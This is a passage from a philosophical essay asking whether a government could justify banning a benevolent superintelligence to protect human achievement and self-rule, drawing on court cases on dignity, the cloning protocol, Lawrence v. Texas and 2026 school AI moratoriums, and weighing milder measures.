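Experiments on a related question suggest that people's preferences depend heavily on the life they already have. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, and he expected people to refuse to plug in. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario and asked students to imagine that they were already plugged in and could leave for their real life. They split roughly evenly between staying and leaving. If everyone valued reality above pleasant experience, nearly all of them should have left. People asked about superintelligence today are also choosing whether to leave the life they know, and grandchildren who grew up with it might refuse just as firmly to give it up.

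In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have known both. Nobody has lived with a superintelligence, so no survey can apply this test now. If one were released, only the generation that lived through the change could compare life before and after, and its members would have formed their habits before the change.

An adapted preference can still have worth. If a man loses his sight and comes to love music more than he ever loved painting, his preference has adapted, but it would be insulting to tell him that his pleasure does not count. Elster himself distinguished adaptive preferences from those that people deliberately cultivate. Someone who understands what a life of effort offers and trains herself to enjoy a quieter one is different from someone who has resigned herself to a quiet life.

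### Can people be wrong about their own good?

Perfectionists say that people can be wrong about what is good for them, and it is hard to disagree. People marry the wrong person, or take jobs for the money and regret it. The University of Portsmouth's *Ruled by robots* (2024) describes a similar finding about algorithms, from an experiment on redistributing money run by researchers at the university and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. According to Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm to a person to decide how much they earned for a set of tasks, yet people were happier with the decisions that humans made.

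If the same held for larger matters, people might vote for a machine government and then like it less than the one they had. But the participants had not necessarily made a mistake, because ideals of fairness motivated them as well as their own interests, and a person can sensibly choose a fairer procedure knowing that she will enjoy the result less. Happiness is also an awkward measure for a perfectionist, whose worry about superintelligence is that people could be happy and still live badly.

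If people can be wrong when they say they would enjoy a life without effort, they can be just as wrong when they say they want to keep striving. A perfectionist who wants to use polls cannot treat the first answer as an adaptation to circumstances and the second as wisdom unless she has an independent reason to think effort is good, in which case she does not need the polls.

She would also have to trust parliament to correct the error. Members of parliament have unusually interesting and influential jobs, and so do the philosophers and scientists who advise them. They have more to lose from a world that doesn't need their work than a man who has packed boxes for thirty years, and they are more tempted to believe that what they would lose is essential to everyone's good. The man may be mistaken about what would make his life go well, but under Dworkin's endorsement condition, a ban would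 do him no good unless he came to value the work it preserved.

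## Earlier bans based on dignity or character, and measures short of a ban

Courts have already decided whether a government may overrule an adult about his own dignity. In October 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, a town south of Paris, banned a show at a local discotheque on the ground that it degraded its performer, Manuel Wackenheim. Wackenheim disagreed and went to court.

### A performer who opposed his own protection

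Wackenheim has dwarfism, and his job was to let customers throw him onto an air bed. He wore protective clothing, and even the French record throw was only 3.3 metres. He was lonely and unemployed before a company hired him for 20,000 francs a month.

The town argued that the show was dangerous and might cause disorder. In *L'atteinte à la dignité de la personne humaine*, Patrick Frydman (1995), the independent adviser to the judges, rejected both arguments and recommended upholding the ban on grounds of dignity alone. The Conseil d'État (1995), France's highest administrative court, agreed that using a disabled person as a projectile violated human dignity, even though the organisers had taken safety measures and Wackenheim took part freely and for pay.

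Wackenheim then complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. According to its decision, *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002), he said that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. His lawyer asked whether courts were now to rule on citizens' happiness. The committee refused to consider most of his claims. It ruled only on whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism, and found that it did not, because customers could not have thrown anyone else. It also accepted that protecting public order can include protecting dignity.

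A neutral reason might have been enough to justify the ban. Frydman pointed out that the advertising drew attention to the performer's disability, that the customers were often drunk, and that the national association of people of short stature had protested. He thought one man's gain could not outweigh the humiliation of a whole community. People with dwarfism need others to treat them as equals whatever they want to do with their lives, so a neutralist could accept this reason for the ban if the shows made others treat them worse. But Frydman also argued that dignity is absolute and that nobody can consent to its violation, which holds Wackenheim to an idea of dignity he rejected.

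A benevolent superintelligence would outdo everybody, so it would not mark out one group as inferior. Supporters of a good-life ban would therefore have to rely on the claim that dignity is absolute. That claim suits them badly, because they want to protect agency, people's ability to act and achieve things for themselves. *“Dwarf Tossing”, Human Dignity and Individual Agency* describes the French case as a conflict between human rights that protect dignity and those that protect agency, and the ruling ended a career that the man involved thought he had finally found.

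French judges have also kept the precedent narrow. In *Commune d'Arcueil* (1997), the Conseil d'État reviewed a town's ban on advertising for sexual message services on Minitel, France's early online network. The court held that immorality could not justify the ban without special local circumstances, and it rejected the town's appeal to dignity because the town had offered nothing to support it. These limits apply to mayors, and a parliament has wider powers. Still, they suggest that a government would need to do more than call an easy life undignified to justify a ban.

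### A game that might spoil the players' character

In 1994 a company called Omega opened a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser devices shaped like sub-machine guns at sensors fixed in the firing corridors and on players' jackets. The city's police authority forbade games in which people shot at one another and threatened a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played. It said that "playing at killing" trivialised violence and went against fundamental values prevailing in public opinion.

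Germany's Federal Administrative Court agreed that the game violated human dignity, because of what it could do to a player's character. The judges thought it could awaken or strengthen an attitude that denied other people's right to respect. They did not base their decision on the game degrading the players who got shot.

Omega used British equipment, and the game was legal in Britain, so the company argued that the order restricted trade within Europe. The European Court of Justice ruled against it in October 2004. According to the judgment in Trüe's *Introduction to EU Law*, Germany did not have to show that other member states shared its view of how to protect dignity. The court also noted that Bonn had banned only the version with human targets. It left it to the German courts to decide whether shooting at people with lasers is undignified.

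Justifying the ban required the claim about character. The authority could have given a neutral reason, that the game made players more likely to hurt people, but the European judges cited no evidence of this, and millions of people play such games without becoming violent.

This is the closest precedent for the fear that superintelligence would make people passive. But a player who stops respecting other people may be a problem for them, whatever kind of life they want, whereas someone who lets a machine write his novel mainly affects himself. His passivity concerns other people if he and most of his fellow citizens also stop paying attention to how the country is run, but then the reason for a ban is to protect self-rule.

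### Cloning, and a ban that would outlast the danger

After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, governments moved quickly to ban human cloning. The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) prohibits any attempt to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Jeremy Laurance wrote in The Independent in January 1998 that 19 European countries had signed it, and called it the first binding international ban on human cloning. The protocol came into force in March 2001.

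The preamble gives two kinds of reason: deliberately creating genetically identical people treats them as instruments, which is contrary to human dignity, and cloning could cause serious medical, psychological and social difficulties for everyone involved. The medical reason is neutral, and it would have been enough to justify a ban in 1998. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts, and no doctor could have justified comparable risks to a child.

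But the medical reason supports a ban only until cloning becomes safe, and the governments wanted the ban to continue after that. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) concludes that cloning would not be justified even in a future where nobody used the cloned child as an instrument. This is the closest precedent for a ban on benevolent superintelligence, because the governments decided in advance that removing a danger would not change their position.

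The report also argues that a random mixture of genes probably gives a person more freedom than genes someone else has chosen. A neutralist could accept freedom as a reason for a ban, but the factual claim is weak. Identical twins lead different lives despite having the same genes, and a clone would also grow up decades after the original.

The ban required people to give up little, however. Very few people want a cloned child, and the protocol still lets scientists clone cells, a technique the explanatory report calls an important tool for developing new therapies. When the United Nations tried to go further, its members split. UN News' *UN committee approves international declaration against human cloning* reports that attempts to agree on a binding treaty had failed. The UN General Assembly's non-binding *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) calls on states to prohibit "all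 forms of human cloning" that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions.

The disagreement was mostly about medicine. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*, Britain and many other countries voted against the declaration because it did not explicitly allow scientists to clone embryos for research. Opponents of that research objected morally to destroying embryos, an objection that has no parallel for superintelligence. But governments that readily agreed not to clone babies refused to give up possible treatments for the sake of dignity, and a ban on superintelligence would require them to give up far more.

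### Moral disapproval in Lawrence v. Texas

The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). Police in Houston had entered John Geddes Lawrence's flat after a report of a disturbance with a weapon, and found him having sex with another man, Tyron Garner. They arrested both men and held them overnight, and a court fined each man $200 under a state law against sex between people of the same sex.

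Texas defended the law as a way to promote morality. It had no neutral reason to offer, since the men were consenting adults in a private home. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine justices, accepted that many people's disapproval came from deep ethical convictions. But he held that a majority may not use the criminal law to enforce such convictions on everyone, and that a long tradition of regarding something as immoral is not a sufficient reason to prohibit it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result, but because Texas punished gay couples for acts it allowed to others.

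Kennedy's principle is a serious problem for the perfectionist, even if she is sincere and most of the country agrees with her. The defenders of the Texas law also thought they had arguments, so she can't distinguish her case from theirs just by saying that hers rests on arguments about what makes a life go well rather than on disgust.

As a matter of law, though, the decision would probably not protect a superintelligence company. Kennedy stressed that the case involved private conduct and no one who might be injured or coerced. A company that builds a superintelligence changes the world for people who never agreed to it. O'Connor noted that American courts usually uphold economic legislation, on the assumption that voters will eventually correct unwise laws. A patient arrested for consulting an illegal machine at home would have a better case than the company, but even she could not claim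 that the law singled out an unpopular group.

Antonin Scalia warned in his dissent in Lawrence v. Texas that Kennedy's reasoning put every law based on morals in doubt, including those against bigamy, prostitution and adult incest. More than twenty years later, most American states still have those laws, though the Supreme Court struck down bans on same-sex marriage in 2015. Liberal states clearly still legislate about morals, but they often also have a neutral reason, such as protecting people from exploitation. Texas lost partly because it had no neutral reason for its ban on gay sex.

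### Why the school bans are different

American officials recently used something like the good-life argument to restrict AI itself, though only for children. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for nearly 600,000 younger pupils (New York City Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). Los Angeles announced its own ban within hours. According to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026), New York's ban runs up to the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14, while the Los Angeles ban covers AI on school devices in every grade.

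New York's reasons included safety and "real, human instruction". New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* tells families that generative AI can make it easier for pupils to "bypass thinking they need to do themselves". Ruth Chang has a very similar worry about skills wasting away.

Few people object in principle to this kind of paternalism. Mill excluded children from the harm principle, and even a strict neutralist can support the bans, because children need to learn to think, whatever lives they later choose. By contrast, a government that forbade adults to use a safe machine because they need practice in thinking would be treating them like schoolchildren.

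The bans may still be a mistake. Axios describes the research on AI's educational value as mixed, and Alyson Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, says AI is very difficult to keep out because companies are building it into so many digital tools. But the districts can easily reverse their bans. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, recounts that both districts blocked ChatGPT around the start of 2023 and were moving away from that policy within months. A country that released a superintelligence might not be able to reverse its decision so easily.

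### Would a ban protect what it is meant to protect?

European judges test a restriction by asking whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it would achieve that aim and whether a milder measure would work as well. German and Canadian courts also ask whether the benefit justifies the harm, a question the European Court of Justice did not take up separately in the Omega case. The test also works well for moral arguments. It could be applied, for example, to a permanent ban on superintelligence that a parliament passed solely to keep striving, achievement and self-rule in people's lives.

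Perfectionists and neutralists disagree about whether that aim is legitimate, and the precedents don't settle it. The French and German judges allowed the state to protect dignity, but by dignity they meant each person's claim to respect, which an idle person has as much as a busy one. Parliament would have to argue that useful work is also part of dignity, and no court in these cases held that it is.

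Even if the aim is legitimate, a ban on superintelligence might not achieve it. A machine that outdid people only at designing drugs would still be legal, and it would take away the cancer researcher's work just as completely. To protect her, parliament would also have to ban narrow systems in medicine, engineering and every other field where people hope to discover something useful. A ban on superintelligence alone would do more to protect self-rule, because a machine that can only design drugs can't run the courts.

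The ban would also have to cover the whole world, because if a machine in another country found the cure, the researcher could soon read about it. The cloning protocol shows that governments can agree on such a treaty, but any of them may leave it at about three months' notice. Few have had a reason to leave, since a country gains little by cloning people, but it might gain a great deal by building a superintelligence.

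### Four milder measures

A ban fails the test of necessity if a less restrictive measure would protect the same things. Parliament could pay for human pursuits, reserve certain decisions for humans, permit only narrow systems, or pass a ban that lapses unless voters renew it.

| Measure | Perfectionists | Neutralists | Libertarians | What it may fail to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for human pursuits | Accept | Accept if the state also supports other ways of life | Accept only if the money is voluntary | Work that other people need |
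| Decisions reserved for humans | Accept | Accept for government | Accept for government but not for private life | Useful discovery, and real control if officials only approve the machine's advice |
| Narrow systems only | Accept if they allow coercion | Accept if the reason is self-rule | Mostly reject | Discovery in every field that has a narrow system |
| Ban that lapses unless renewed | Accept if they allow coercion, though many would want it permanent | Accept if each renewal has a public reason | Mostly reject, but some might accept a pause | Everything, once voters let it lapse |

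Support for human pursuits is the easiest measure to accept, and moderate perfectionists, who oppose compulsion, would go no further. The government could fund human-run laboratories, orchestras and prizes for work done without AI. To avoid Quong's charge of insulting people, officials could treat these pursuits as one way of life among several that deserve a share of the budget. But a grant can pay a researcher's salary without making anyone need her results.

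Parliament could help a little by asking for a benevolent superintelligence to withhold some answers. It could leave an undeciphered script to historians, for example, and little would be lost, since nobody would die if the work took another century. Historians who were simply curious about the answer might resent this, and the others would know that the machine could supply it. Withholding answers would still preserve more real discovery than a game does. But the policy could not extend to medicine without letting patients die, and the perfectionist's complaint about lost usefulness is strongest in medicine.

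Reserving decisions for humans protects self-rule more directly. A law could require legislators and judges to be human, and let voters switch off any machine that advised them. Neutralists can support this because it concerns who has authority over everyone. Libertarians can support it as a limit on government, provided the law does not stop people from letting a machine manage their own savings.

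Such a law would achieve little if judges simply read and signed the machine's verdicts. Parliament could require judges to write down their own decision before seeing the machine's advice, and to hear some cases without it. It could also make hospitals and ministries practise running without the machine for a week each year, so that switching it off remained possible. These rules would be inconvenient, and officials would be tempted to drop them because the machine was nearly always right. Self-rule would not require a ban on superintelligence if the rules held, but defenders of self-rule would have a much better argument for one if they failed.

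A policy of permitting only narrow systems is still a ban on superintelligence, but it is drafted to leave as much as possible legal, as the cloning protocol is for work on cells. It would suit steerers, who mainly want people to keep control. It would disappoint a perfectionist who cares most about achievement, since a few dozen narrow systems could make most of the useful discoveries, leaving few for people. Libertarians would say that it still punishes engineers who have wronged nobody, and regulators would have to decide when a collection of narrow systems had become a general one.

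A ban that lapses unless voters renew it would restrict people as much as a permanent ban while it lasted, but it would let them reconsider. New York's moratorium is a small example. Officials there said it would give them time to study the technology's effects, according to News From The States. A time limit does not make a perfectionist reason neutral, so Rawls would still want a public reason at each renewal, at least if the superintelligence might govern. But the limit would partly answer the complaint that one generation was deciding for all later ones.

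For the perfectionist, the drawback is that the ban would probably end. Suppose there is a vote every five years, and each time voters have a 90 per cent chance of renewing the ban. The chance that it survives ten votes, or fifty years, is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. Voters would have to renew the ban every time, but a single vote to release the machine could be irreversible. Someone who values self-rule has to accept some of that risk, because voters who are allowed only one answer aren't deciding anything. She could reasonably ask for two votes a few years apart before a release, so that a brief change of mood didn't settle the matter permanently.

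### Weighing the cost

Suppose a superintelligence would save a million lives a year, and narrow systems could save 900,000 of them. A ban that left the narrow systems legal would lead to 100,000 more deaths a year, or half a million over the five years between votes. A ban that also kept medical discovery for humans would have to forbid the narrow medical systems, so the full million would die every year. These figures are invented, but a ban that protects human achievement will always do more harm than one that doesn't, because delaying the discoveries that matter most to other people harms them most.

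Supporters of a ban might try to avoid this weighing by calling dignity absolute, as Frydman did. The German court in the Omega case likewise suggested that dignity was too fundamental for the court to need to ask whether the ban was proportionate. That position is easier to hold when a ban takes little away. Omega could still offer its customers fixed targets, and hardly anyone needed a clone. Wackenheim lost his job, which was a much greater loss, and Frydman admitted that his own argument was morally embarrassing. Patients could lose their lives to a ban on superintelligence, which is worse than losing a job, and they too could say that their dignity was absolute.
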